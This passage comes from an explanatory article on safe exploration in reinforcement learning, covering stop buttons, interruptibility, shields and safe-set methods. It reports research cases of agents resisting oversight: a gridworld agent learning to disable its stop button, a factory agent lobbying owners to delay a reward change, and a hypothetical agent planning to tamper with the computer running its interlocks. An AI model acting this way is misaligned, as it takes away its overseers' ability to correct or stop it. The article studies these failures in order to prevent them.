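The agent should therefore explore early on. Now suppose it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the change will never come rises to 102/103. Another trial is then worth at most

(102/103) · 0.9 · 0.5 + (1/103) · 1 ≈ 0.455,

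even on the generous assumption that the agent gets full reward at once if the change ever comes. This is less than 0.5, so the agent takes the safe action. The safe action teaches it nothing, so its beliefs stay the same and the calculation comes out the same way at every later step. The agent never explores again. In fact, the same calculation rules out further trials after any failure from step 9 on.

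If the change comes at step 200, this agent will earn 0.5 forever when it could earn 1, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The agent puts the chance of this at less than 1%. The example contains no trap, and a failed trial loses only one step's reward. The agent stops exploring because it discounts the future, like the rational bandit player that Rothschild described in 1974. A risk of permanent harm would give it another reason to stop.

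How much a Bayes-optimal agent explores depends on its prior. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, a theoretical Bayes-optimal agent that treats every computable environment as possible. They showed that a *dogmatic prior* can make AIXI follow any computable policy, as long as that policy's expected reward doesn't fall too close to zero. The prior puts most of its weight on an environment in which any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. Since the agent never departs from the policy, it never sees evidence against this belief.

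A milder prior is enough to keep our robot from ever trying B. If the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that B is a second stairwell, it values B at no more than 0.5, so it will always choose A's 0.6.

A Bayes-optimal agent can also make the opposite error and accept a small chance of ruin, because it avoids exploring only when it expects exploration to do more harm than good. Suppose a robot knows A and B well, barely discounts the future, and believes that D has a 10% chance of being a stairwell and otherwise delivers every parcel. D is then worth about 0.9 to it, more than B's 0.8, so the robot opens D on the first morning. If its probabilities are accurate, one such robot in ten is lost.

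Leike and Hutter note an exception: in ergodic environments, the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the agent looks further and further ahead. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that this result requires the agent's prior to cover only ergodic environments, so the designer has to rule out traps in advance.

### Objections to the theorem

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns the infinite limit and sets no time by which the agent will be destroyed. An agent could behave with perfect caution for a million years, then start exploring, and still be asymptotically optimal. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular machine will come to harm during its service life. Lattimore and Hutter made a similar point about their own results, writing that in practice people usually care about more immediate behaviour. Estimating the risk over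 a finite life requires a calculation like the one for ε = 0.1, using the actual exploration rate and the actual dangers.

The range of environments is another weak point. In the comments on Cohen's post about the paper, *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, one reader objected that "any computable environment" includes universes in which the laws of physics change tomorrow, and that someone who is sure they won't change can do well without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen agreed that an optimal policy exists for the true environment, but replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

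In the paper, one author describes wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing a great deal.

The objection does weaken the theorem, because the proof relies on environments that give no perfect reward until the 101st or the millionth attempt, and few designers would worry about those. But the choice between knowledge and safety doesn't depend on such environments. In the two-building example, there are only two possibilities for what is behind D, both quite ordinary, and the robot cannot do well in both.

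The standard itself is also open to question. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general learning agents, recommends skepticism about asymptotic optimality because, in uncertain environments with traps, an agent can achieve it only if it is "sufficiently gung-ho in its exploration" to fall into them. On this view, the theorem is a reason to give up asymptotic optimality, not to think that every capable agent is doomed. Cohen and colleagues largely agree, and write that the field needs to settle what it is trying to achieve because the familiar goals are unsuitable.

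Wei Dai asked in the same discussion why the paper didn't simply recommend Bayes-optimality. Cohen answered that a Bayes-optimal agent does less badly at trading off learning against safety, but that nothing ensures it strikes the right balance, since almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior. His advice was "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would leave exploration to a person or another trusted party, as the paper's agent, Mentee, does.

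Rohin Shah thought this went too far. He argued that an agent with a good model of its environment can explore where it is uncertain about the reward but confident that no permanent harm will follow, as a person does when trying a new food. An agent that explores this way is no longer guaranteed to eventually find the best policy. If our robot somehow knew that A, B and C were safe, it would test those three and never find out about D.

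### Does the problem go away with capability?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has argued that accidental mistakes during exploration are not really a safety problem. He defines an accident as a failure that the agent didn't intend or wouldn't endorse. Making an agent that avoids such failures, he argues, is the same task as making one that is good at achieving its goals, which developers work on anyway. He thinks the useful part of safe exploration research deals with exploration that the training process adds from outside, which can conflict with earning reward now.

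Cohen and colleagues take the opposite position to Hubinger's, though not in reply to him. They accept that some exploration problems, such as crashes of self-driving cars, will disappear in practice as AI advances. They chose to study general environments because a result limited to small, fully visible ones would leave open the hope that every other exploration problem will disappear too. Their theorem applies to any agent that chooses actions, observes the results and cannot exclude any computable environment in advance. An agent still fits that description however intelligent it becomes, so they call the problem fundamental.

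A more capable robot might learn about door D without opening it, by reading the sign on it, noticing that nobody ever comes back out, or finding the floor plan. If no such evidence exists, even the most intelligent robot can't tell the two buildings apart and can only weigh how likely each one is.

Part of the disagreement is about whose standards determine what counts as a mistake. When the robot with accurate beliefs takes a 10% risk on door D and falls, it has made no mistake by its own standards, and the fall is not an accident under Hubinger's definition. But the building's owner has still lost a robot, and might well have refused the risk if asked.

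Forced exploration is a different case, and here the two positions are closer than they look. Suppose Holtman's agent FPX, which acts at random at a fixed rate X, knows for certain from the floor plan that door D is a trap. Its plans will all avoid D, but with X at 0.1 its random draws will still pick D on 2.5% of mornings, and its chance of surviving 100 days will still be 8%. Better learning and planning cannot change that figure as long as the designer leaves the random rule in place. Hubinger has suggested that such blind exploration is in one sense easy to make safe, because if the agent's ordinary policy is safe, the designer only has to make sure that the environment is safe on average under random action. That is true, but in this example the designer would have to find door D and block it before the robot's first morning.

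## What does random action do to stop buttons and other safeguards?

Many proposed agents have a stop button, or a way for their owners to change the agent's goals. A designer can try to guarantee that the agent has no reason to interfere with such a safeguard, but guaranteeing that the safeguard will still work in a year is much harder, because the agent could still break it by acting at random.

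Suppose door D now opens onto a cupboard containing the receiver for the robot's stop button, instead of onto the stairwell. If the robot drives in, it smashes the receiver. It gains nothing by doing so and never plans to use D. But if it acts at random 10% of the time, the receiver has an 8% chance of lasting 100 days, the same chance the robot had when D opened onto the stairwell.

### Two properties that survive random action

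In his 2020 paper, Holtman studies an agent whose owners can replace its reward function through an input terminal. His example is a car factory that at first earns 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric one. After six steps, the owners change the reward for a petrol car to −2. An ordinary agent that foresees this diverts resources to lobbying the owners to delay the change. In his simulations, if its lobbying is effective enough, the owners never make the change.

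Holtman's remedy is to give the agent extra reward, called a balancing term, when its reward function changes. The term equals the future reward the agent could have expected under the old function minus what it can expect under the new one, so the agent loses nothing by the change. He proves two properties of the resulting agent.

- **S1:** in every state, the agent takes the same action as an agent whose current reward function will never change.
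- **S2:** the agent is indifferent to who or what controls future changes of its reward function. If two environments differ only in how the terminal's future signals come about, the agent takes the same action in both.

S2 does not remove every reason to lobby. In a second version of the factory, where the owners attack the machinery if the terminal seems to have stopped working, the agent lobbies again at some intermediate levels of lobbying power, even though S2 still holds.

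Both properties compare the actions of two agents. These actions would sometimes differ if the agents explored independently, so Holtman assumes that both agents draw the same random numbers. When they explore, they take the same random action. Otherwise they follow their plans, which the proofs show to be identical. The assumption matters little, because without it the two agents would still take each action with the same probability.

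Comparing the two robots does not reveal damage, though. If the draw is door D, both robots smash their receivers on the same morning, and S1 and S2 still hold. Holtman notes that S2 concerns only the agent's internals. A learning agent can therefore satisfy it from the moment its owners switch it on, when it knows almost nothing about its surroundings. It could not reliably satisfy a rule such as "never break a vase" that early, because it would first have to learn what breaks vases.

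### A stopped agent that still explores

Holtman's 2021 paper defines an agent with safety interlocks, which are mechanisms that stop a machine under certain conditions. The agent has an operating mode, m, that starts as "go". It changes permanently to "stop" if someone presses the stop button, if a time limit runs out, or if the expected total reward of the agent's plan exceeds a maximum, which would suggest that the agent has become dangerously powerful. The policy is

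π(o, s, m) = the planned action, if m is "go";
π(o, s, m) = do nothing, if m is "stop".

The planning world has no interlocks, so the agent can go on acting there after someone presses the button. It therefore has no direct incentive to protect itself from the button, but it may have an indirect one, for example if its best plan is to threaten people and they could use the button to stop it.

Holtman lists "unsafe exploration" among the ways the agent could still damage an interlock: a random action could accidentally make one of the agent's actuators, such as a robot arm, hit the interlock. He argues that designers can reduce this risk but never prove that it is zero, so they should give a powerful agent several safeguards that are unlikely to fail together. The limit on expected reward would not help here, because the agent calculates expected reward from its plan, which contains no random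 actions.

Holtman leaves exploration out of the definition to keep it short. A designer who adds the random rule from FPX, his agent that explores at a fixed rate X, must decide where to put that rule. The table shows the consequences of each choice, which are inferred from the definitions and are not among his theorems.

| Position of the random rule | Mode is "go" | Mode is "stop" |
|---|---|---|
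| inside the "go" case | random with probability X, otherwise the plan | nothing |
| outside both cases | random with probability X, otherwise the plan | random with probability X, otherwise nothing |

If X is 0.1 and the robot takes one action per second, a robot with the second design would make a random move about every ten seconds while stopped. The two designs behave identically until an interlock triggers, so a test that never stops the robot would not reveal the mistake.

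Putting the rule inside the "go" case helps only once the robot has stopped. Until then, a random action can destroy the receiver, and then pressing the button has no effect.

### Suspending exploration near the agent's computer

The interlocks run on the agent's own computer, so the computer needs protection too. In Holtman's 2020 design, the computer stands in a separate building with five metres of mostly empty space around it, and sensors report anything that enters this space. The agent loses reward for as long as a breach lasts.

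The 2021 version gives a formula for the penalty. The designer caps the reward for each step, which limits the total the agent could gain by tampering to B. Each step of a detected breach carries a penalty of β·B. With β at 200, even a plan with a 99% chance of evading the sensors has an expected penalty of at least 0.01 × 200 × B, or 2B, which is twice the most the agent could gain.

A penalty can change what the agent plans to do, but not the actions it picks at random. Holtman therefore adds a rule against random exploratory actions during a breach. Suppose a robot moves half a metre per step and a random move takes it into the zone. It would need about nine more steps to reach the computer, and it would have to plan all of them, even though the penalty gives it a strong reason to turn back. The rule can't prevent the first random step, and it wouldn't help if a single action could carry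 the robot across the whole zone.

The penalty deters the agent only if the agent predicts it correctly. In a thought experiment from the 2020 paper, the agent considers painting pink polka dots on a robot and sending it into the zone to tamper with the computer. The agent has no record of such a robot entering the zone, and it wrongly estimates the chance of triggering the penalty at 0.027% per step. Random exploration inside the zone might correct this error, but the rule forbids it, so the agent would have to learn about breaches in some other way, such as in a simulator.

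### Why interruptions can mislead a learning agent

An agent that keeps learning may learn from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, which is more important and earns more reward. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. These shutdowns mean that going outside often earns nothing, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

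An agent that explores at random may also learn to disable its stop button. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a small grid in which an agent earns reward by staying on a blue square, and pressing a big red button moves it off that square. Through ε-greedy exploration, the agent eventually learns that it earns more in the long run if it first walks to the button and disables it. The proposed remedy is to feed the agent simulated observations while the button is pressed, so that it still sees itself on the blue square and has nothing to gain by leaving.

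Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy. When someone presses the button, the agent follows an interruption policy, such as "stop moving" or "step back from the cliff", and records the action it was made to take. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, under any pattern of interruptions, it eventually learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

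Q-learning passes this test under certain conditions, and SARSA fails. One example in the paper has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 0.9, or earn 1 and move to the second state. There it earns 1 again, unless an interruption forces it to take an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, always moving on is worth 2 and always staying is worth 1.8. If the agent obeys at least half of the interruptions in the second state, moving on is worth at most 1.75, which is less than staying.

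SARSA learns to stay in the first state because its estimates account for future forced actions, while Q-learning's estimates ignore them, so it still learns to move on. To fix this, SARSA only has to draw the next action in each update from its own uninterrupted policy, even if the agent then does something else.

Later work shows that whether a method is on-policy or off-policy does not reliably predict how an agent responds to safeguards. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* examines several learning rules in environments that may replace the agent's chosen action with another. One extension of SARSA to this setting matches Q-learning. With another version, which uses the replaced action in its updates, the agent tries to disable the off-switch, according to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022). Evolution strategies, which vary whole policies, also behave differently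 from Q-learning. A designer therefore has to check which action enters each update.

### How often the agent must ignore the button

Interruptions can also prevent exploration. If an operator presses the button every time the robot is in the lobby, and the robot always obeys, it never tries a door of its own choosing. Orseau and Armstrong therefore make the agent obey a press only with probability θ, which has to rise towards 1 over time, but slowly. For a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, they prove that the following schedule works, where n is the number of visits to the current state and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1:

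ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n.

If the operator presses the button on every visit, the agent explores freely only when it both ignores the press and draws a random action, which happens with probability c·c′/n. These probabilities add up to infinity, so by the Borel–Cantelli argument the agent never stops exploring. If the chance of ignoring a press fell as 1/n instead, the sum would be finite and exploration would end.

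With both constants at 1, the robot has a 10% chance of ignoring a press on its hundredth visit, and makes about ten free exploratory choices in its first 10,000 visits. With c′ at 0.1, the chance of ignoring a press on the hundredth visit falls to 1%, but the robot makes only about one free exploratory choice in the same period. In both cases, the robot is most likely to ignore the button at the start, when it has learned the least. An operator can compensate to some extent by holding the button down, because the robot makes a new random draw at every step to determine whether it ignores the button. If that chance is 10% at each step, the robot would keep going for three steps in only one case in a thousand.

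Holtman summarises this work as showing that the bias from interventions can disappear over time, provided that their frequency drops to zero. The theorem has no such condition. Orseau and Armstrong stress that θ is a setting inside the agent, not a measure of how often people press the button. People may press it at every step for ever, and the share of steps with an interruption then rises towards 100%, because the chance that the agent ignores a press drops to zero. Holtman's condition fits unrepaired SARSA better, because its estimates would approach the uninterrupted values if interruptions died out and exploration continued.

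The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other is a more serious limitation, since people often press a stop button to prevent something irreversible. Suppose again that D leads to the stairwell, and that every morning the operator presses a button that sends the robot through B. If both constants are 1 and the greedy choice is never D, the robot takes D on day n with probability 1/(4n). The earlier robot with ε = 1/t had the same odds and was certain to fall eventually. A designer who knows of such a danger should make the robot obey every press there and give up the guarantee that it learns everything.

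Orseau and Armstrong extend their result to an agent that can face any deterministic computable environment. They offer the agent as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent must resist being shut down. It is a modified version of Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which explores in random bursts. Had they kept the original rate of one burst per t steps, θ could have risen only as 1 − 1/log(log t), and the agent would still ignore 38% of presses after a million steps. They made the bursts more frequent, which allows θ to rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1) and reduces the share of ignored presses to 7%. But the new agent also takes many more random actions. At step 10,000, it starts bursts about 50 times as often as the original.

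### Several agents

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows that agents can also learn from each other's interruptions. In the paper's example, Adam's self-driving car is in front of Bob's on a narrow road. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is too close. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely, and when snow falls, Adam can't safely slow down.

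With several learning agents, the best policy for each depends on the others, so "eventually optimal" no longer works as a standard. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that exploration never ends and that interruptions don't affect what an agent learns from a given state, action and set of current estimates. Q-learning agents meet this standard if they see everyone's actions and follow a suitable exploration schedule, but not if they see only their own actions.

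For example, suppose two robots each receive a reward of 1 if they choose the same door, A or B. The second robot currently prefers B, and its button forces it to take B. If someone presses that button at every step, the second robot takes A only when it ignores the press and explores, with probability (1 − θ)·ε/2. With ε at 0.1, this probability is 5% without interruptions and 0.5% when θ is 0.9. The first robot observes only that choosing A is rarely rewarded.

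The remedy is to tell every agent whether any agent was interrupted in the current step, and to discard the steps in which one was. Discarding data can mislead an agent. If a designer removed every step that ended in a certain room, the agent would conclude that it could never reach that room. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the method is safe in their model, where an interruption depends on the situation before the step and not on its result.

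Button presses disrupt exploration more as the number of agents grows, because the proof relies on moments when all of them explore at once and none obeys a press. Suppose ε is 1/log t, θ is 1 − 1/log t, and people press every button at every step. After a million steps, such a moment occurs about once in 190 steps for one agent, once in 36,000 for two, and once in 250 billion for five. El Mhamdi and colleagues say they designed the schedule for this worst case. In practice, they say, people would press the buttons less often, so agents could explore less and obey sooner.

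## Can exploration be confined to actions that are known to be safe?

A stop button does not help when a single action does all the damage. Suppose again that door D opens onto the stairwell. By the time an operator sees the robot go through it, it is too late to press the button. The designer can instead try to exclude door D from the robot's exploration.

To explore using only safe actions, the robot or its designer has to know something about an action before the robot tries it. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call safe exploration hopeless unless the agent starts in a safe place. Researchers have therefore looked for kinds of prior knowledge that are easier to supply than a complete list of dangers.

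### Staying where the agent can get back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as the ability to return to a home state. The designer picks this state and a safety level δ. A policy is δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random time can get home with probability at least δ. For example, a helicopter learning to fly should be able to land safely with at least that probability whenever its owners end the experiment.

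The prior knowledge here is a belief, which assigns a probability to each environment the agent might be in. The Bayes-optimal robot discussed earlier believed that D had a 10% chance of being a stairwell and would otherwise let it deliver every parcel, so it opened D. A robot with δ at 0.95 should not open D, however large the possible reward, because its chance of getting back is only 90%. It could technically meet the limit by tossing a coin to decide whether to open D, since its average chance of getting back would then be 95%. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm removes such gambles by taking the action that scores best on safety whenever its plan mixes several.

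Some simpler definitions of safety fail. Suppose D leads to a room, and the robot is 80% sure that the door also opens from the inside. The door opens either every time or never, so the robot has an 80% chance of getting out. But if the robot plans with the average of the possible dynamics, each attempt to leave has a separate 80% chance of success. Ten attempts would all fail only once in ten million cases, so the room looks safe. Requiring only that a way back exists also fails. If the room has two exits, one to the lobby and one to the stairwell, the robot can be certain that one of them is a way back but not know which, and so have only an even chance of picking it.

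Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in all large cases. They therefore impose a stricter condition that is easier to check. The algorithm first finds the best policy for getting home, using the average dynamics but subtracting a penalty for uncertainty at each step. It then looks for the most informative exploration policy whose penalised chance of return is still at least δ. In the room, the penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt, and the robot expects to need 1.25 attempts. This lowers the estimated chance of return from 100% to 60%, which is below the true 80%. The method is cautious in this way provided that the belief is right.

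Moldovan and Abbeel tested it on a simulated rover that explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees, so it could enter craters that it couldn't leave. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain, measured as the reduction in entropy of its height map.

| Safety level δ | Information gained |
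|---|---|
| no constraint | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious rover in the table learned more than twice as much. A rover that applied the 0.98 limit to the average dynamics did as badly as the unconstrained one. These figures come from one patch of terrain, but the safety constraint also increased the share of squares explored in randomly generated grid worlds.

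The algorithm makes a new plan after every step, and as Turchetta and colleagues point out, the safety guarantee applies to each step and not to the whole run. The risk can therefore add up over a long mission. If the rover took the maximum 2% risk on 35 separate occasions, its chance of still being able to return would be about 49%.

### Growing a safe set from a safe start

SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with a few actions that the designer knows to be safe and gradually adds similar ones. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) lists what the algorithm needs: an initial safe set, a threshold h that some measure of safety must never fall below, and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast that measure can change as the action changes.

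Suppose the robot is learning how fast to drive down a corridor. The safety measure is the gap, in centimetres, between the robot and the end wall when it stops, and h is 10. The designer knows that 1.0 metre per second is safe and that changing the speed by 0.1 changes the average gap by at most 5 cm, so L is 50. The robot drives at 1.0 several times and fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates the average gap at every speed, with a margin of error. At 1.0, the estimate is 32 cm with a margin of 4, so the lower confidence bound l is 28.

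A new speed x′ enters the safe set if, for some speed x that is already in it,

l(x) − L·|x′ − x| ≥ h.

For a speed of 1.3, this gives 28 − 50 × 0.3 = 13, so 1.3 is safe even though the robot has never driven that fast. For 1.4 it gives 8, so the robot may not try 1.4 yet. The robot then tests 1.3 and finds a gap of 25 cm with a margin of 5. The lower bound at that speed rises to 20, and the safe set grows.

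| Speed (m/s) | Guaranteed gap after tests at 1.0 | Guaranteed gap after tests at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 28 cm | 28 cm |
| 1.3 | 13 cm | 20 cm |
| 1.4 | 8 cm | 15 cm |
| 1.5 | 3 cm | 10 cm |
| 1.6 | none | 5 cm |

SafeOpt narrows the safe speeds to those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, then tests the one whose result is most uncertain, rather than choosing at random.

The method's weak point is that L may be set too low. If the gap could actually shrink by 10 cm for each 0.1 increase in speed, the first test at 1.3 could have driven the robot into the wall. According to *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019), a designer can derive L from a limit on the function's norm, which measures how irregular the function is, but must then know that limit. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), a survey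 of 18 algorithms, lists estimating an unknown L as an open problem. Some popular variants of SafeOpt drop L, so their safety depends entirely on the model's confidence bounds. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several constraints at once, for tuning robots from settings that engineers already know to be safe.

SafeOpt assumes that the agent can try any safe action at any time, but an agent that moves through an environment also has to get to a state and back. Turchetta and colleagues therefore let the agent visit a new state only if it can reach that state from the current safe set and return through states it has classified as safe. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never breaks the safety threshold and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. (Here δ is the chance of failure, not the chance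 of return.) The theorem assumes that the agent knows where each move leads and is uncertain only about whether the move is safe.

They too simulated a rover on Mars, on an area of 120 by 70 metres with a crater and a steep hill. Each run ended after 525 measurements or at the first attempted unsafe move. Their algorithm explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. A rover that moved at random attempted one after some exploration. A rover that checked slopes but not return routes quickly got stuck, and one that checked return routes but not slopes entered the crater and then attempted an unsafe move. A rover that checked both but ignored which measurements would enlarge the safe set stayed safe but explored slowly. The theorem doesn't cover this test, because Turchetta and colleagues used narrower confidence intervals than it requires and did not use L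 to decide which moves were safe.

Neither method would help our robot with its doors unless similar doors led to similar places. The robot can't infer anything about door D from its experience of doors A and B.

### Shields

A shield is a program that blocks any action that could lead the agent to break a rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a list of safety rules and an *abstraction*, a simplified model of the environment. The abstraction needs no probabilities or rewards. It may include events that never happen, but it must include every possible event that is relevant to the rules.

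One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres a second, and users draw 0 to 1. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its new position for at least three seconds. The agent has to learn to save energy within these rules.

The shield treats the problem as a game against an opponent who controls the flow of water within those ranges. In every situation, it works out which actions leave the agent able to obey the rules whatever the opponent does next. It forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with nobody drawing water would fill the tank to 100. A check that looked only one second ahead would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, and it would then be too late to prevent an overflow.

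A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace the choice if it is unsafe. With either version, the agent can still explore at random among the permitted actions. If the designer of an ε-greedy robot knows that D is a trap, blocking D raises the robot's chance of surviving 100 days from 8% to 100%.

Learning algorithms that converge without a shield still converge with one if the agent can observe the shield's internal state and the shield chooses replacement actions by a fixed rule. When the shield replaces an action, the designer can either penalise the agent's original choice or assign it the reward from the replacement. Either way, the trained agent may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

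Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in small simulations:

- On two grids, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls, a moving opponent or, on one grid, staying on a bomb for more than two steps. Only the unshielded Q-learning agents incurred penalties for breaking the rules.
- A car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield it was still crashing at the end of training, and with one it never crashed.
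- In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield enforced rules about when a submarine must surface, and the agent's performance was about the same with and without it.
- In the water tank, shielded agents reached the best policy considerably sooner than unshielded ones.

The shields for the grids, the car and the tank took two seconds or less to compute. But the abstraction for the grids was exact, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. If the tank's valve could let in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres could cause an overflow even with the shield on. The guarantee does not cover this case because the game counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the agent.

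### A budget for exploring

In some settings, no single action is disastrous, but too many poor ones together are. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website, but whose total revenue must never fall more than 10% below what the present version would have earned. The prior knowledge here is a default action that the company trusts, which is to keep using the present version.

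Suppose the robot knows that door A, its default, delivers 60% of parcels, and its owner accepts 10% fewer deliveries than that. The robot must then average at least 0.54 expected deliveries a day. Each day at A adds 0.06 to its budget. Trying door B could use up 0.54, because an untried door might deliver nothing, so the robot has to take A for nine days before it can try B once. Once its lower confidence bound for B exceeds 0.54, further trials of B no longer reduce the budget.

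Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, picks an action by the usual upper-confidence rule and takes it only if the budget would stay at or above zero even on a pessimistic estimate. Otherwise it takes the default. With K alternatives to the default, n rounds, a permitted loss α and a default reward μ₀, its regret is at most of the order of

√(K·n) + K/(α·μ₀),

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term is the worst case for an ordinary upper-confidence method, and the second is the price of caution. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a price of this order in the worst case. It is a modest one, since it grows only logarithmically with time. A simpler method, which builds up a large budget first and then explores freely, multiplies the first term by 1/(α·μ₀), or about 17 for our robot.

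In simulations with a default worth 0.5 and alternatives worth 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as the unconstrained method at α = 0.1. Another algorithm, which had to meet the limit only at the end of the run, lost less reward because it could explore early, but it broke the limit in early rounds.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (May 2026) uses a stricter rule, which requires every round to earn at least a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's expected reward. The agent then can't use surplus reward from earlier rounds to make up for a bad one. Our robot could never try B under this rule, because it cannot rule out in advance that B delivers nothing. The rule is workable in the paper's setting because a single formula relates each action's features to its reward, so the agent can learn about other actions from the results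 of one.

A budget does not protect against traps. After nine days at A, the robot would have enough budget to try one unknown door, and if it picked D, it would never deliver again. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the general point that in an environment with many states, an exploratory policy may put the agent in a state from which even the baseline policy performs badly, so the agent has to be more cautious than in a bandit problem.

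### Does safety require more data?

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) studies an agent that explores without any reward signal and must afterwards be able to find a good policy for any reward function. The agent therefore has to explore its environment broadly, which a safety constraint could make much harder.

In this model, the agent acts in episodes that all begin in the same state. It knows the cost of each action in each state, and the total cost of an episode is at most 1. The expected cost of every episode must stay below a limit τ. The agent starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is at most τ − κ, and it knows the margin κ.

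At first the agent follows only the baseline. Once its model of the environment is accurate enough to confirm that the baseline is safe, it considers every policy whose estimated cost, plus an allowance for error, is within the limit. From these it picks the policy about which it is most uncertain, follows it, updates the model and repeats. In the version for small environments, with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the number of episodes it needs for accuracy ε is at most of the order of

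(H·S²·A/Δ²) · (1/ε² + 1/κ²),

leaving out logarithmic factors and assuming that no constraint applies after exploration. Here Δ is the difference between τ and the cost of the safest possible policy. The best bound without a safety constraint is H·S²·A/ε².

The phrase "nearly no additional" in the title therefore applies only if Δ and κ are treated as constants. If Δ is 0.1, the bound is at least 100 times larger than without the constraint. The actual increase may be smaller, since this is only an upper bound, but a designer with a tight safety limit shouldn't assume it will be negligible.

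The baseline policy supplies the first safe data, and its margin below the cost limit makes room for everything the agent tries later. Suppose the limit is 0.10 and the baseline's expected cost is 0.05. A policy that follows the baseline in 95% of episodes and incurs the maximum cost of 1 in the other 5% has an expected cost of 0.0975, which is within the limit. Huang and colleagues' proof uses mixtures of this kind to show that an agent confined to safe policies can also learn about unsafe ones. In their version for larger environments, the agent also uses part of the margin to act at random, with probability κ/6, at two steps in each episode.

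The theorem's "zero constraint violation" refers to expected cost, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit. That is reasonable for a mobile network's power consumption, one of the paper's examples. If the cost stood for the destruction of a robot, the same guarantee would allow the robot to be destroyed in almost one episode in ten, even though the first loss would end the learning.

### Counting accidents during training

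A test at the end of training doesn't measure how many accidents an agent had while learning. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the collection that includes the whisky test, has an environment in which an agent must cross a small island to a goal without stepping into the water. At each step the agent observes its distance from the nearest water, and it should stay out of the water during learning as well as afterwards.

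OpenAI's Safety Gym, released in 2019, applied the same idea to simulated robots that move to targets, press buttons and push boxes among hazards. It records costs separately from rewards, and one of its main measures is the average cost per step over all of training. Many methods that researchers have tested on it increase the penalty for costs while the agent exceeds a limit. The agent has to exceed the limit to learn to respect it, so it can have many accidents early on and still achieve a good final score. Shields and safe sets aim to prevent even the first accident, but they need more prior knowledge.

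### What stays unlearned

An agent that never leaves its safe set can't find out what lies outside it. Turchetta and colleagues' rover left some safe ground near the crater unexplored because it didn't have enough data to be confident that the ground was safe. The rover could climb 30-degree slopes, but the researchers set its limit at 25 degrees, so it would have refused any route with a slope in between, even if that route was the only way to a large safe area.

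SafeOpt may also be unable to reach the best action. Suppose the robot in the corridor would hit the wall at speeds between 1.6 and 1.9, but a different braking system takes over at 2.0 and makes that the best speed. If its bounds are correct, SafeOpt will never try 2.0. It could classify 2.0 as safe from measurements at a slower speed only if the guaranteed gap stayed above 10 cm all the way up to 2.0, but then it would also classify 1.7 as safe, even though the robot would hit the wall at that speed. SafeOpt can therefore find only the best speed among those it can reach from its starting point through safe speeds.

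Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their method, and argue that it is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state. If a shield blocks D and D would have delivered every parcel, our robot will never discover this by exploring. It can correct the mistake only with information from another source, such as a person who has been through the door.

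## Can a person, a simulator or old data do the exploring instead?

The building's manager may already know what is behind door D. If she tells the robot, it doesn't have to open the door to find out. The robot could also learn about D from a simulated building or an earlier robot's log. In each case the exploring happened elsewhere, and the robot's safety depends on how well it was done.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

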